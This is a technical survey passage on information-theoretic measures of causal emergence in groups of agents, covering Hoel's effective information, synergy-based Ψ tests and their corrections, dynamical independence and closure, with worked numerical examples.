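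Philosophers have also objected that EI can favour merging states with different effects. For example, consider two agents that are negotiating. In each round they are making new offers, repeating old ones, or deadlocked:

| Now | Next: offering | Next: repeating | Next: deadlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Repeating | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Deadlocked | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Merging the first two states into "still talking" raises EI from 0.73 to 0.76 bits, and no other merge does as well. The merged description gives the pair a 10% chance of deadlock in the next round, but the actual chance is zero if they are making new offers and 20% if they are repeating old ones. The 10% figure is correct only if an experimenter starts the pair in each of the two states equally often. If the experimenter uses a different mix of the two states, the chance of deadlock will be different.

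The merged description also becomes inaccurate over time. It implies that a pair that is still talking has a 19% chance of being deadlocked two rounds later, but the full matrix gives 22%, even if the pair is equally likely to start in either of the two states. The figures differ because the merged description assumes that the two states remain equally likely, whereas after one round the pair is twice as likely to be repeating offers as making new ones. In some other systems, the best way to merge the states changes with the length of the time step, so two researchers who sample the same group at different rates could disagree about whether it shows causal emergence.

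### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel has since revised the theory. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, gives a first version, and Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, gives the one published in a journal. The new theory replaces EI with two older ideas about causes. For a cause c and an effect e,

- sufficiency = P(e | c), the probability of the effect given the cause
- necessity = 1 − P(e | not c), where "not c" means that the system was in one of its other possible states.

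Hoel illustrates necessity with a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact positions and speeds of the air molecules are enough to predict the reading. The room's temperature is necessary for that reading, but the exact positions and speeds are not, because countless other arrangements of the molecules would also produce it.

In the eight-state chain, the move from state 3 to state 5 has a sufficiency of 1/7. Its necessity is 0.88, because a system starting in one of the other seven states, chosen at random, would move to state 5 with probability 6/49, or 0.12. After the eight states are merged into two, each merged state is both sufficient and necessary for the state that follows it, so sufficiency and necessity are both 1.

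To score a whole description, one averages sufficiency and necessity over all possible moves, weighted by how likely they are, then adds the two averages and subtracts 1. Alternatively, one can use determinism minus degeneracy, which the original theory calls effectiveness. The original theory multiplies effectiveness by log₂ n to get EI. The new theory drops that factor, so a description no longer scores higher just for having more states.

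#### Many levels at once

The original theory picks out the one level with the highest EI. The new one follows a path from the micro level upwards, merging a little more at each step, and records how much each step adds to the score. The total gain along the path is the amount of causal emergence. Using effectiveness, merging the seven random states of the eight-state chain one at a time gives:

| States left | Score | Gain |
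|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | – |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The total gain is 0.82, and about half of it comes from the last step. Hoel calls such a system "top-heavy".

Hoel also measures how evenly the gains are spread over the path, using the entropy of the steps' shares of the total gain. He calls this *emergent complexity*. It is zero if one step provides the whole gain, and highest if every step contributes equally. He compares two eight-state systems. The first falls into two groups of four interchangeable states, with no structure in between, and has an emergent complexity of 1.67 bits. In the second, one state in each group behaves differently from the others, which creates intermediate levels. The journal version gives this system 2.56 bits, while the earlier version gave 2.07.

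A system can have high emergent complexity without having several real levels. The eight-state chain has only one natural grouping, but its emergent complexity is about 2 bits out of a possible 2.58. The value is high because the path splits a single merge into six smaller ones, and the gain in causal strength is divided among them.

Hoel also tries a shortcut that works directly from the micro-level matrix, using its singular values. These numbers show how strongly the matrix preserves differences along separate directions. The eight-state chain has two singular values of 1 and six of 0. The shortcut discards the first value and keeps any of the remaining seven that are above the average of those seven, which leaves one. This result describes the chain better than 2 bits of emergent complexity does, and it suggests that the two methods do not always measure the same thing.

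Another limitation is that the analysis follows only one path from the micro level to the top, though there are usually many. By default, Hoel chooses the longest path to the description with the highest score. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the theory to all the levels of a system. They report that even simple systems have a hierarchy of levels that contribute to how they work, built from a small subset of the possible descriptions.

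#### Which objections it meets

The new theory can detect causal emergence even when the experiments at the two levels match. Take a system with two groups of four states, in which each state leads at random to any member of its own group. If the experimenter sets all eight states equally often, each group comes up half the time, so the experiments match. EI is 1 bit at both levels, so the original theory detects no emergence. The new score rises from 0.33 for the individual states to 1 for the groups.

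This answers the complaint about interventions, but Aaronson's point about prediction still holds. Both the macro and micro levels carry 1 bit. The macro level scores higher because 1 bit is all that two states could carry, but only a third of what eight states could. The theory now measures how reliable the links in a description are, rather than how much information they convey.

The difference matters when a reliable description leaves out a lot of detail. Hoel gradually changes a system of this kind until each state leads only to itself. Just before that point, the micro level carries almost 3 bits and the two groups carry only 1, yet merging still slightly raises the new score. He suggests putting log₂ n back in when the goal is a single description that is both reliable and detailed.

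The new theory deals with mixtures more directly by requiring each merged description to be consistent with the micro level. Hoel's test starts the system in every possible state, follows it for five steps at both levels, and rejects the merge if the predictions differ at all. "Still talking" fails at the first step, because a pair that is making new offers has no chance of deadlocking immediately. Descriptions that pass the test give the right predictions for several steps, which also removes most of the problems that arise over time.

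But a test this strict works only if the probabilities are known exactly. A matrix estimated from a log of real agents will have small errors in every row, so almost every merge would fail. Hoel mentions that one could relax the requirement, but the result would then depend on how much inconsistency the researcher allowed.

Hoel denies that causal emergence is merely epistemic. He argues that even if a macro-level state is reducible to micro-level states, its gain in sufficiency and necessity is not. But Dewhurst's argument does not rely on any particular measure, so changing the measure does not affect it. Hoel agrees that causal emergence disappears if the micro level has no randomness and no two states lead to the same next state. He considers it an open question whether the lowest level of physics meets these conditions.

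### Agents whose rules change

Both versions of the theory start from a fixed matrix of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, where the next state depends only on the present one. A group of learning agents has no such matrix, because these probabilities change as the agents learn.

Estimating a single matrix from a long log can show causal emergence where there is none. Suppose that a group has eight states, seven of which form a ring. The agents' current rule moves the group a fixed number of places around the ring, from zero to six, and leaves the eighth state unchanged. At any moment the system is completely predictable, so its EI is 3 bits, and merging states could not raise it.

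Suppose that the agents occasionally learn a new rule, which changes the number of places, and that over the whole log they use all seven numbers equally often. Pooling the data averages over these rules and makes the transitions look random, with each of the seven states leading to each of the seven with probability 1/7. This is Hoel's eight-state chain. A researcher would calculate an EI of 0.54 bits, find that merging raises it to 1 bit, and report causal emergence even though the group never had any.

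One could avoid the problem by including everything the agents have learned in the micro-level state. Their learning procedure may well be fixed, and if so, the enlarged system would again have a fixed matrix. But for agents that run on language models, the state would include billions of weights. The same state would almost never occur twice, so one could not estimate the probabilities from a log. Setting the system to every state equally often would also be pointless, because nearly all settings of the weights would produce gibberish.

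A more practical method is to copy the agents at one moment, turn off the copies' learning, and run them from each state of interest. This is much easier with software agents than with termites. If the copies could still learn, the experimenter's interventions would teach them something and change the matrix during the measurement. Repeating the procedure at several points in training would give a series of matrices, each showing how the group would behave if learning stopped at that point. The series could show whether causal emergence grows or shrinks as the agents adapt to one another.

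Agents still have memory when learning is turned off, which is also a problem for Kubík's method. In the team of a coder and a reviewer, what happens after "approve" may depend on whether the reviewer has already rejected the code five times. The labels would need to include enough of the history that earlier events don't affect what happens next, and each addition multiplies the number of states.

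The researcher would also have to decide what it means to set the team to "approve". They have to put a specific message in the transcript, and "Looks good" may lead to different behaviour from "I have run all the tests and they pass". The same problem arises with "still talking". The result will depend on which messages the researcher uses and how often, and the transition matrix doesn't specify either.

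## Testing for information that only the agents together carry

Unlike Hoel, Rosas and colleagues compare the whole group with its separate agents. In their theory, a macro-level variable is emergent if it helps predict the group's future in a way that no single agent's state does. They and Hoel both use the term "causal emergence", but for different properties, and a group can have one without the other.

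The theory relies on *partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010. It divides the information that several sources carry about a target according to which sources carry it.

### Four parts and three equations

Suppose the sources are two agents, and the target Y is the outcome of a decision they make together. The information they carry about Y has four parts:

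- *redundant* information, which each agent carries separately;
- information *unique* to the first agent;
- information unique to the second agent;
- *synergistic* information, or *synergy*, which is available only to someone who knows the states of both agents.

Mediano and colleagues illustrate redundant and synergistic information with a pair of eyes. Information about colour is redundant, because you still have it when you close either eye. The information about depth that comes from combining the two views is synergistic.

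A researcher can calculate three quantities from data, and each is a sum of some of the parts:

- I(X₁;Y) = redundant + unique to 1
- I(X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to 2
- I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to 1 + unique to 2 + synergistic

There are three equations and four unknowns, so in general the data do not determine the size of any part. One has to add a fourth equation, which is usually a formula for redundancy. The simplest is *minimum mutual information*, which takes the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions:

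redundant = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}.

### The dispute over redundancy

Suppose a project goes ahead only if two agents both vote yes, and each votes by flipping a fair coin. The outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the two votes together determine it. One vote carries 0.31 bits, because a no stops the project, while a yes leaves a 50% chance that it goes ahead. Minimum mutual information therefore gives a redundancy of 0.31 bits, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy.

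But the two votes are independent, so it is odd to treat them as containing the same information. One could instead require that independent sources have no redundancy. Each vote's 0.31 bits would then be unique to it, and the synergy would be only 0.19 bits:

| Rule for redundancy | Redundant | Unique to each agent | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum mutual information | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
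| None between independent sources | 0 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Rosas and colleagues also describe a direct definition of synergy, which comes from research on data privacy. It defines synergy as the most information an announcement can give about the target while revealing nothing about either source on its own. Here, one could announce whether the votes differ. If they do, the project does not go ahead, and if they don't, it has an even chance of going ahead. That announcement carries 0.31 bits about the outcome, so this definition gives a third answer.

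Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that many of the rival formulas agree in practice. But some of the requirements behind the formulas contradict one another, so none is best for every purpose. Riedl and Rosas describe minimum mutual information as the standard choice for normally distributed variables, but say it may be unsuitable for other variables.

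A contradiction of this kind can arise with only two coins. Two agents each flip a fair coin, and the target is the list of both results. If independent sources have no redundancy, each agent carries 1 unique bit and there is no synergy. If the target is then reduced to whether the coins differ, this becomes the XOR example, in which the full 1 bit of information is synergistic.

Discarding part of the target has created synergy. Many people would want a formula to rule this out, because the shorter target contains nothing that was not in the longer one, but any formula that does so must assign redundancy to some independent sources. Minimum mutual information is one such formula. It assigns 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy to the original list, even though the two coins are independent.

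Fortunately, one quantity does not depend on the choice of formula. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) = synergistic − redundant.

In the voting example, the difference is 0.19 bits, whichever row of the table one uses. A positive difference means there must be some synergy, and Rosas and colleagues base their main test on this.

### The Ψ test

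Let Xⱼ be the present state of agent j, V the present value of the macro-level variable, and V′ its value at some later time. Rosas and colleagues define

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′).

The first term measures how well the macro-level variable predicts its own future. The sum adds up how well each agent's state predicts that future. If Ψ (psi) is positive, the variable counts as emergent under the theory.

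The argument has three steps:

1. V is a function of the agents' states, so it cannot predict V′ better than all those states together do. Ψ is therefore no larger than I(X;V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′), where X is the joint state of all the agents.
2. That difference is no larger than the synergy that the agents carry about V′.
3. The synergy about V′ is no larger than the synergy about the group's complete next state, because discarding part of a target cannot create synergy.

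A positive Ψ therefore means that the agents carry synergy about the group's next state. Rosas and colleagues prove that agents carry such synergy exactly when the group has some emergent macro-level variable. They state the result for V itself, but their proof shows only that such a variable exists.

They present the test as valid for any redundancy formula with a few basic properties. One of these is the disputed rule in step 3, so the test is less neutral than it may appear.

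The main advantage of Ψ is that it requires only comparisons between pairs of variables, whereas the number of parts in a full decomposition grows faster than exponentially with the number of agents. Its disadvantage is that a positive value is sufficient for emergence but not necessary, so a zero or negative value does not rule emergence out.

V must also depend only on the agents' recorded states. Rosas and colleagues warn that a variable unrelated to the system will have a positive Ψ if it can predict itself. For example, the day of the week predicts the next day perfectly, but the agents' states may carry no information about it. If so, using it as V would give a Ψ of 2.8 bits, regardless of what the agents were doing.

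A positive Ψ can be evidence about causation if an experimenter sets the agents' states, but it is normally evidence about prediction if the researcher only records them. Mediano and colleagues point out that the causal and predictive interpretations agree if the researcher has measured everything relevant, but an unrecorded common influence can make them differ.

### Parity that persists

Suppose each agent in a group holds a random bit, and all the bits change at every step. Only their *parity*, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even, tends to last. It stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9.

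Let V be the parity. As in the earlier example of an agent that copies another nine times in ten, the mutual information I(V;V′) is 0.53 bits. A single agent's bit carries no information about the parity, so every term in the sum is zero:

Ψ = 0.53 − 0 = 0.53 bits.

No single agent's bit predicts anything about the next step, including that agent's own next bit. Kubík's subtraction would also detect nothing here, because every combination of bits can occur.

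Rosas and colleagues call a variable emergent of *order* k if it carries predictive information that no set of k or fewer agents has. The parity of ten agents, for example, is emergent up to order 9, because even nine of the agents together predict nothing.

This also makes the information fragile. If one agent is missing from the log, the parity of the other nine is random at each step, and Ψ falls to zero. Riedl and Rosas describe a general trade-off in which synergy lets a group encode more information, but redundancy protects against the failure of a single part.

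Agents can respond to one another even when no two of them appear linked. For instance, all but one could choose their new bits by flipping coins, while the last looks at everyone's old bits and the others' new ones, then usually picks the value that preserves the group's parity. A researcher who examined the agents two at a time would see only random bits.

Rosas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence. In *downward causation*, the macro-level variable predicts the next state of a particular agent in a way that no single agent does. In *causal decoupling*, it predicts a macro-level property in a way that goes beyond the individual agents, both now and later. They test for the two kinds with

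- Δ = maxⱼ [I(V;Xⱼ′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ′)]
- Γ = maxⱼ I(V;Xⱼ′)

where Xⱼ′ is the later state of agent j. A positive Δ is sufficient for downward causation. A positive Ψ together with a Γ of zero is sufficient for causal decoupling.

In the parity example, Δ and Γ are both zero, so the example is a case of causal decoupling. Rosas and colleagues compare the parity to a "statistical ghost" that persists without affecting any individual agent.

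A different rule illustrates downward causation. The current parity determines the first agent's next bit, and the other agents flip coins. The next parity is then random, so Ψ is zero and the main test does not detect the effect. But the current parity predicts the first agent's next bit perfectly, while no single agent's current bit helps predict it, so Δ is 1 bit.

### Counting a shared bit ten times

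Ψ can also miss synergy when the agents hold some of the same information. Suppose ten agents each hold a private bit, and the parity of these bits now always persists. Each agent also holds a copy of a common bit, which is set at random at the start of each run and never changes. The common bit could represent which of two nests a colony is using.

Let V consist of the common bit and the parity. V has 2 bits of entropy and predicts itself perfectly, so I(V;V′) is 2 bits. Each agent knows the common bit but not the parity, so it carries 1 bit about V′. This gives

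Ψ = 2 − (10 × 1) = −8 bits.

Yet the parity is just as synergistic as before. The formula should subtract the common bit only once, but it subtracts it ten times, once for each agent that holds it. With n agents, Ψ is 2 − n bits, so even a group of two would fail the test.

A researcher who chose the parity alone as V would have found a Ψ of 1 bit, but making that choice requires knowing beforehand which part of the macro-level variable is redundant.

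Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this double-counting. Their first correction adds back the information that all n agents share:

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × (information shared by all n agents).

In the example, this is −8 + (9 × 1) = 1 bit, which is the right answer.

The first correction does not help if one agent lacks the common bit. Ψ is then 2 − 9 = −7 bits, and the correction adds nothing back because no information is shared by all ten agents. The second correction also includes information shared by groups of n − 1 agents. Nine agents share 1 bit, so it adds that bit back eight times and again gives −7 + 8 = 1 bit.

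Further corrections deal with smaller and smaller groups, and the complete series gives the synergy itself. Each correction adds more terms to calculate, so researchers can stop when they think the result is accurate enough. In one simulated flock, the first correction alone turned a negative Ψ positive.

The price is that one has to choose a redundancy formula again, which Ψ had avoided. Sas and colleagues use minimum mutual information in their case studies. With that choice, the complete series simplifies to

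I(V;V′) − maxⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′),

or how well the macro-level variable predicts itself, minus how well the best single agent predicts it. This is a much easier test to pass than the original.

Minimum mutual information also compares only amounts of information, not what the information is about. Suppose the ten agents form two teams of five, each with its own common bit, and V consists of both teams' bits and the parity. Ψ is 3 − 10 = −7 bits. This calculation subtracts each team's bit five times instead of once, so adding each bit back four times gives −7 + 8 = 1 bit.

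But minimum mutual information treats the two bits as the same, because every agent carries 1 bit about V′. It adds back nine bits instead of eight, so the corrected Ψ is 2 bits. The extra bit is whether the two teams' bits differ, which also caused the contradiction in the coin example.

### Agents that never interact

Positive values can be misleading too. Suppose ten agents each have a number, such as a position along a line. At every step, an agent's new number is 0.9 times its old one plus fresh random noise:

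X′ = 0.9X + noise.

The agents never interact, and their noise is independent. We assume that the noise is normally distributed and that the agents have run long enough for the spread of their numbers to settle. The macro-level variable V is the mean of those numbers.

For two normally distributed variables with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²). The mean has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, so I(V;V′) is 1.198 bits. One agent accounts for only a tenth of the variation in the mean, so r² falls from 0.81 to 0.081, and that agent carries 0.061 bits. Therefore

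Ψ = 1.198 − (10 × 0.0609) = 0.589 bits.

The mean is emergent by this test, even though the agents do not influence one another. The result does not depend on having ten agents, since Ψ is 0.45 bits with two and approaches 0.61 bits as the group grows. Ψ also stays positive if 0.9 is replaced with any other number between 0 and 1.

This happens because each agent's number is less informative when the others are unknown. One number alone gives you only 0.06 bits about the next mean, because the other nine agents act as noise, but it adds 0.26 bits if you already know the other nine numbers. Ψ subtracts 0.06 bits for each of the ten agents, so it does not account for everything they contribute.

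The first correction makes the problem worse. With minimum mutual information, it raises Ψ to 1.137 bits because it assumes that all ten agents carry the same 0.061 bits of information. If the ten agents moved in lockstep, Ψ would be −10.8 bits and the corrected value would be zero. Both the original and corrected values are therefore higher for agents that ignore one another than for agents that move in lockstep.

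Riedl and Rosas would accept the zero for the second group, since they argue that perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. But this does not explain why the first group should score so highly.

The problem is even clearer with two agents that each flip a coin once and keep the result forever. Let V be whether the two results differ. V never changes, and neither result alone carries any information about it, so Ψ is 1 bit, its maximum. Under Hoel's original theory, the pair has no causal emergence because the pair's effectiveness is already 1.

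Calculating the synergy exactly, instead of estimating it with Ψ, would not fix this problem, because the synergy is at least as large as Ψ under any redundancy formula with the properties that Rosas and colleagues require. Their warning about variables unrelated to the system does not apply to these cases, because the mean and "whether the coins differ" are both exact functions of the agents' states.

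A defender could reply that the theory is about prediction and that its definition of emergence doesn't require interaction. The mean does predict its own future better than any single agent does. Similarly, an insurance company can predict its total claims much better from last year's total than from any one customer's file, even if its customers have never met.

This reply is consistent, but it means that a positive Ψ is not evidence that agents are coordinating, or even that they affect one another. To investigate either, a researcher also needs a *null model*, which is simulated or shuffled data without that effect.

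Riedl and Rosas note that researchers often compare Ψ with its value in permuted data, but the result depends on the kind of permutation. Scrambling the order of the time steps stops the agents' numbers from persisting, so Ψ falls to about zero and 0.589 bits looks large by comparison. A better method is to combine agents from separate runs and recalculate the mean, which preserves each agent's persistence but removes any interaction between them. For the ten independent agents, Ψ would still be about 0.589 bits, so the original value would be unremarkable.

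Even then, interaction does not necessarily raise Ψ above its value in the null model. If the agents copy one another, the resulting redundancy can lower Ψ, so a difference in either direction may be worth investigating.

### Decomposing effective information

Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, combine this approach with Hoel's by decomposing effective information (EI).

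Setting every joint state with equal probability removes any correlation between the agents. Yang and colleagues argue that there is then no redundancy, so everything that an agent carries individually is unique to it. The synergy about a target T is what remains:

synergy = EI(all agents → T) − Σⱼ EI(agent j → T).

This is never negative when the agents have a finite number of possible states. The method requires no correction for double-counting and no choice of a further formula. However, using it in effect means accepting one side of the dispute over redundancy, because minimum mutual information can assign some redundancy to independent sources. For the project that needs two yes votes, the new method gives 0.19 bits of synergy, as in the second row of the table.

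In the first parity example, the synergy about the group's complete next state is 0.53 bits, the same as Ψ. In the second example, the experimenter can set the ten copies of the common bit to different values. If each agent keeps its own copy, the total EI is 11 bits and the agents individually account for 10, so the synergy is 1 bit without any correction.

The agents might instead resolve disagreements by majority vote, which would add more synergy. A researcher could not tell which rule they follow from a log of the group's normal behaviour, because their copies never disagree.

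Rosas and colleagues had already objected that Hoel's theory, by setting every state with equal probability, may count transitions that the system never makes in practice. The same objection applies here. If the agents never disagree about the common bit, it is unclear why their response to a hypothetical disagreement should affect a measure of what the group does now.

The method deals better with agents that never interact. Yang and colleagues measure the synergy of a whole system with its complete next state as the target. For the two agents that keep their coins, the synergy is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits. It is also zero for any other group of agents that do not affect one another.

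The result depends on that choice of target, though. If the target is "whether the coins differ", the synergy is 1 bit again. With this method, discarding part of the target can create synergy, so a researcher who picks a convenient summary as the target can reintroduce the problem.

Agents can interact and still have zero synergy. If one agent copies another's bit at every step, for example, a single agent's state is enough to predict the result. Yang and colleagues compared six simulated networks of eight nodes. A fully connected network had almost no synergy when its nodes only copied. The network with the highest synergy had no separate modules, and each of its nodes responded to the parity of several others.

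They also calculate downward causation for each agent by using that agent's next state as the target. They divide it into synergy among the other agents and "flexibility", which is how much the agent's own state changes its response to the others. For example, suppose the first of three agents copies the third agent's bit, but flips the copy if the first and second agents both hold a 1. The downward causation on the first agent is 0.81 bits, of which 0.5 are flexibility and 0.31 are synergy between the other two.

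Another of their examples shows how coarse-graining can affect synergy. Six agents form three pairs, A, B and C, and a pair counts as on if either of its members is on. The first member of A turns on if B and C were both on a step earlier, and the second turns on if B was on and C was off. So A is on exactly when B was on a step earlier. In the same way, B copies C, and C copies A.

There is a lot of synergy at the level of individual agents. The other two pairs carry 0.57 bits of it about the next state of A's first member alone. There is none at the level of pairs, because each pair just copies another and merging the agents has hidden the synergy inside the pairs. Merging also raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits, so the system has causal emergence in Hoel's original sense. The new method therefore finds no synergy in the description that is better under Hoel's theory.

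Yang and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to interpret models of how a system behaves, rather than to infer causes directly from records. With software agents, an experimenter may be able to set the states directly. Otherwise, the experimenter can train a model on the records and experiment on that, as Yang and colleagues did with a neural network that forecasts air quality. But setting the agents' states independently will often give the model combinations unlike any in its training data, and its predictions for them may be wrong.

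## Finding a macro-level description that predicts itself

To calculate Ψ for a large group, a researcher has to supply the macro-level variable, V. Yuan and colleagues list this requirement among the method's limitations. The choice of V can change the sign of Ψ. For the ten agents that each held a copy of a common bit, Ψ was 1 bit when V was the parity alone, but −8 bits when V also included the common bit.

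Several researchers have therefore proposed standards that a good macro-level variable should meet. Most of these standards share the idea that an observer should be able to predict the variable from its own past, without checking what each agent is doing. A computer can then search for variables that meet such a standard.

### From G-emergence to dynamical independence

The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed an early definition called *G-emergence*. The G stands for Granger causality, which counts one series of measurements as a cause of another if its past improves forecasts of the other. Rosas and colleagues restate the definition using *conditional mutual information*, I(A;B|C), which is how much A tells an observer about B if the observer already knows C. A variable V is G-emergent if

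- I(V;V′|X) > 0, so V helps to predict its own future even for an observer who knows every agent's state;
- I(X;V′|V) > 0, so the agents' states help to predict V's future even for an observer who knows V.

*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) describes such a variable as both autonomous from its parts and causally dependent on them.

The first condition is hard to meet. If a researcher calculates V from the agents' states, anyone who knows those states already knows V, so I(V;V′|X) is zero. V can still improve a forecast in practice if the forecasting method makes poor use of the agents' states. Suppose two agents each hold a bit, V is whether the bits differ, and V never changes. A forecast that only takes a weighted sum of the bits cannot compute V, so including V improves it. A more flexible forecast would gain nothing from V. The measured autonomy therefore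 depends on the forecasting method as well as on the group.

Barnett and Seth's *Dynamical independence* (2021) reverses the second condition by requiring that the agents' states add nothing to a prediction of V from its own past. No variable can therefore meet both definitions.

They measure any departure from independence with

T = H(V′ | past of V) − H(V′ | past of V and past of X),

where "past" includes the present. This quantity is the *transfer entropy* from the agents to V, and Barnett and Seth call it V's *dynamical dependence*. If T is zero, V is dynamically independent.

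In their example, an astronomer who knows the average position and total momentum of the stars in a galaxy can predict both without tracking any individual star. Most summaries do not have this property. Predicting the next value of an arbitrary formula that combines the stars' positions would almost certainly require information about the individual stars.

The definition can also account for changing surroundings. For a termite colony, this would mean adding past weather to both terms of the formula. Otherwise, the positions of individual termites might seem to improve the forecast only because they reveal whether it has been raining.

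### A different question from Ψ

Take the ten agents that never interact, each of whose numbers is 0.9 times its old value plus fresh noise. Averaging over the agents gives

new mean = 0.9 × old mean + average noise.

An observer who knows the old mean gains nothing from the ten separate numbers, so the mean is dynamically independent, even though nothing in the group is coordinated. Ψ is also positive here, but in other groups the two measures disagree:

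| Group | V | Ψ (bits) | Dynamical dependence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents that never interact | mean | 0.59 | 0 |
| Ten agents in lockstep | mean | −10.8 | 0 |
| Ten agents that flip fresh coins at every step | number of heads | 0 | 0 |
| Four agents with parity that sometimes persists | parity | 0.19 | 0.31 |

In the last group, each of the four agents holds a random bit. If the first two agents' bits match, the parity of all four stays the same at the next step. If they don't match, the next parity is random. So the parity stays the same 75% of the time, which gives 0.19 bits of self-prediction. No single agent's bit predicts anything, but an observer who sees all four bits also knows whether the first two match, which adds 0.31 bits.

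The measures disagree because Ψ compares V with the agents one at a time, whereas dynamical dependence compares it with all of them together. A high Ψ means that V carries information that single agents lack. Zero dynamical dependence means that an observer who knows V can ignore the agents when predicting V's future. Barnett and Seth acknowledge that this can happen even when V predicts nothing, as in the row with the coins.

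Differences between agents can break the independence even if the agents never interact. Suppose one agent's number persists as before, while a second agent's number is pure noise with the same spread. Their mean is no longer independent, because predicting its next value well requires knowing how much of the current mean came from the agent that persists. Even with the mean's complete history, knowing the separate numbers adds 0.14 bits of information about the next value.

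If the agents are all alike, though, too many variables pass the test. For the ten identical agents, every weighted average is dynamically independent. One such average gives all the weight to the first agent, so the "macro-level" variable is just that agent's number.

### Closed levels

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) develops the same idea by comparing emergent levels to software. The result of adding two numbers on a computer depends on the numbers, but not on what the electrons in each transistor are doing. The paper calls a macro-level description *informationally closed* if its own past predicts its future as well as the complete micro-level past does, over any number of steps.

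Grouping past histories that give the same forecast describes what a closed level computes. Each group is a *causal state*. In Hoel's eight-state chain, the first seven states give the same forecast, so they form one causal state and the eighth forms another. These are the two states Hoel obtained by maximising effective information (EI).

The causal states and the transitions between them form a small machine that generates the process. A macro-level description is *computationally closed* if merging states of the micro-level machine can produce the description's own machine. For a summary of the group's present state, informational closure guarantees computational closure. The reverse is not true, because a summary can follow simple rules of its own while the agents' states still contain information that would improve the forecast.

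One of their examples is a standard model of gas molecules in two connected chambers, which can also describe agents in two rooms. At each step, a randomly chosen agent moves to the other room with probability q. If q is 0.5 and six of ten agents are in the first room, the number there falls by one with probability 0.3, rises by one with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities are the same whichever six agents are there, so the count is closed. The agents never interact, so closure is no better than dynamical independence as evidence of coordination.

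Closure still has a practical use. Some refugee simulations track every person, though aid agencies mainly need to know how many people will be in each camp. Under certain conditions the counts are closed, so one can simulate them directly. The amount of computation then depends mostly on the number of places, not the number of people.

A system can have several closed levels at once. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues describe a walker that moves at random over a network of tightly connected communities. One can predict its next community without knowing its exact location. If some communities are the same size, one can also predict the size of its next community without knowing which one it is in now.

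#### Descriptions that are closed but trivial

A description is always closed if it never changes, because it then predicts itself perfectly, or if it is pure noise, because it then cannot be predicted at any level. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues identify such cases by looking at the machine for each description. In both cases the machine has only one causal state, so it computes nothing.

They illustrate the difference with two rules for cells arranged in a ring, each holding a bit:

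- Under the first rule, a cell's new bit is the parity of its own old bit and its two neighbours' old bits. Each old bit counts three times, so the parity of the whole ring never changes.
- Under the second rule, a cell uses its own old bit and only one neighbour's. Each old bit counts twice, so the parity of the whole ring is always even after the first step.

The parity predicts itself perfectly under both rules, but it retains 1 bit of information about the ring's initial state under the first rule and none under the second.

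Comparing the machines also avoids counting the same level twice. If two parts of a system are exact copies of each other, each is closed, but they have the same machine, so they count as one level. The test does not exclude the case of agents in two rooms, because the count of agents has a machine with a separate state for every possible number.

This theory also provides a way to search for closed levels. A merge of states is *strongly lumpable* if the next merged state depends only on the present merged state, however the system started. Algorithms for finding such merges already exist, and one could apply them to the causal states. "Still talking", the merged description of a negotiation, fails this test, as it failed Hoel's consistency test. Both tests are too strict for probabilities estimated from a log.

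### Two ways a summary can fail

For real data, one needs to measure how far a description is from being closed. Liu and Zhang (2026) do this in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them. They compare two procedures: running the agents for a step and then summarising the result, or summarising the agents first and then applying the macro-level rule. If the description is closed, both give the same answer. The *closure defect* is the largest difference between the two answers over all the starting states of interest.

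The description "still talking" gives a 10% chance of deadlock in the next round, but the actual chance is either zero or 20%. Its closure defect, measured by the error in that chance, is therefore 10 percentage points.

The second defect concerns the step from the macro level back to the micro level. It is large if the summary leaves out too much to stand in for the states it covers. For example, if eight states each lead only to themselves and we merge them into two groups of four, the closure defect is zero because the system never leaves its group. But someone who knows only the group has to guess among four states. A constant summary is worse, since it also has no closure defect but leaves all eight states possible. Liu and Zhang say that a usable coarse-graining needs both defects to be small.

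To establish emergence in this framework, the researcher must show that a coarse-graining has small defects and improves a chosen property, such as EI. The coarse-graining must also satisfy the researcher's constraints and do more than rename things.

The framework applies to static descriptions too. Liu and Zhang took two networks of 450 nodes and merged the nodes of each into nine communities. The efficiency and density of connections and the amount of clustering all rose in one network but fell in the other, whose communities formed a ring. The reduction in size was the same, so it cannot explain the difference.

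Researchers choose both the property and the constraints, so they could choose ones that favour the description they already like. Liu and Zhang warn that the criterion could then show only that "a preferred description scores better by a preferred measure". They recommend justifying these choices before looking for a good coarse-graining.

### Searching for weighted sums

*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* had already suggested searching for macro-level variables that are functions of the parts but as causally independent of those parts as possible. Barnett and Seth do this for linear systems, in which each new value is a weighted sum of old values plus noise.

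The search takes a linear model, which the researcher can fit to records of the agents. For each possible number of weighted sums, it returns the set with the lowest dynamical dependence. Barnett and Seth demonstrate the search on a worked example and propose using it on recordings of brain activity.

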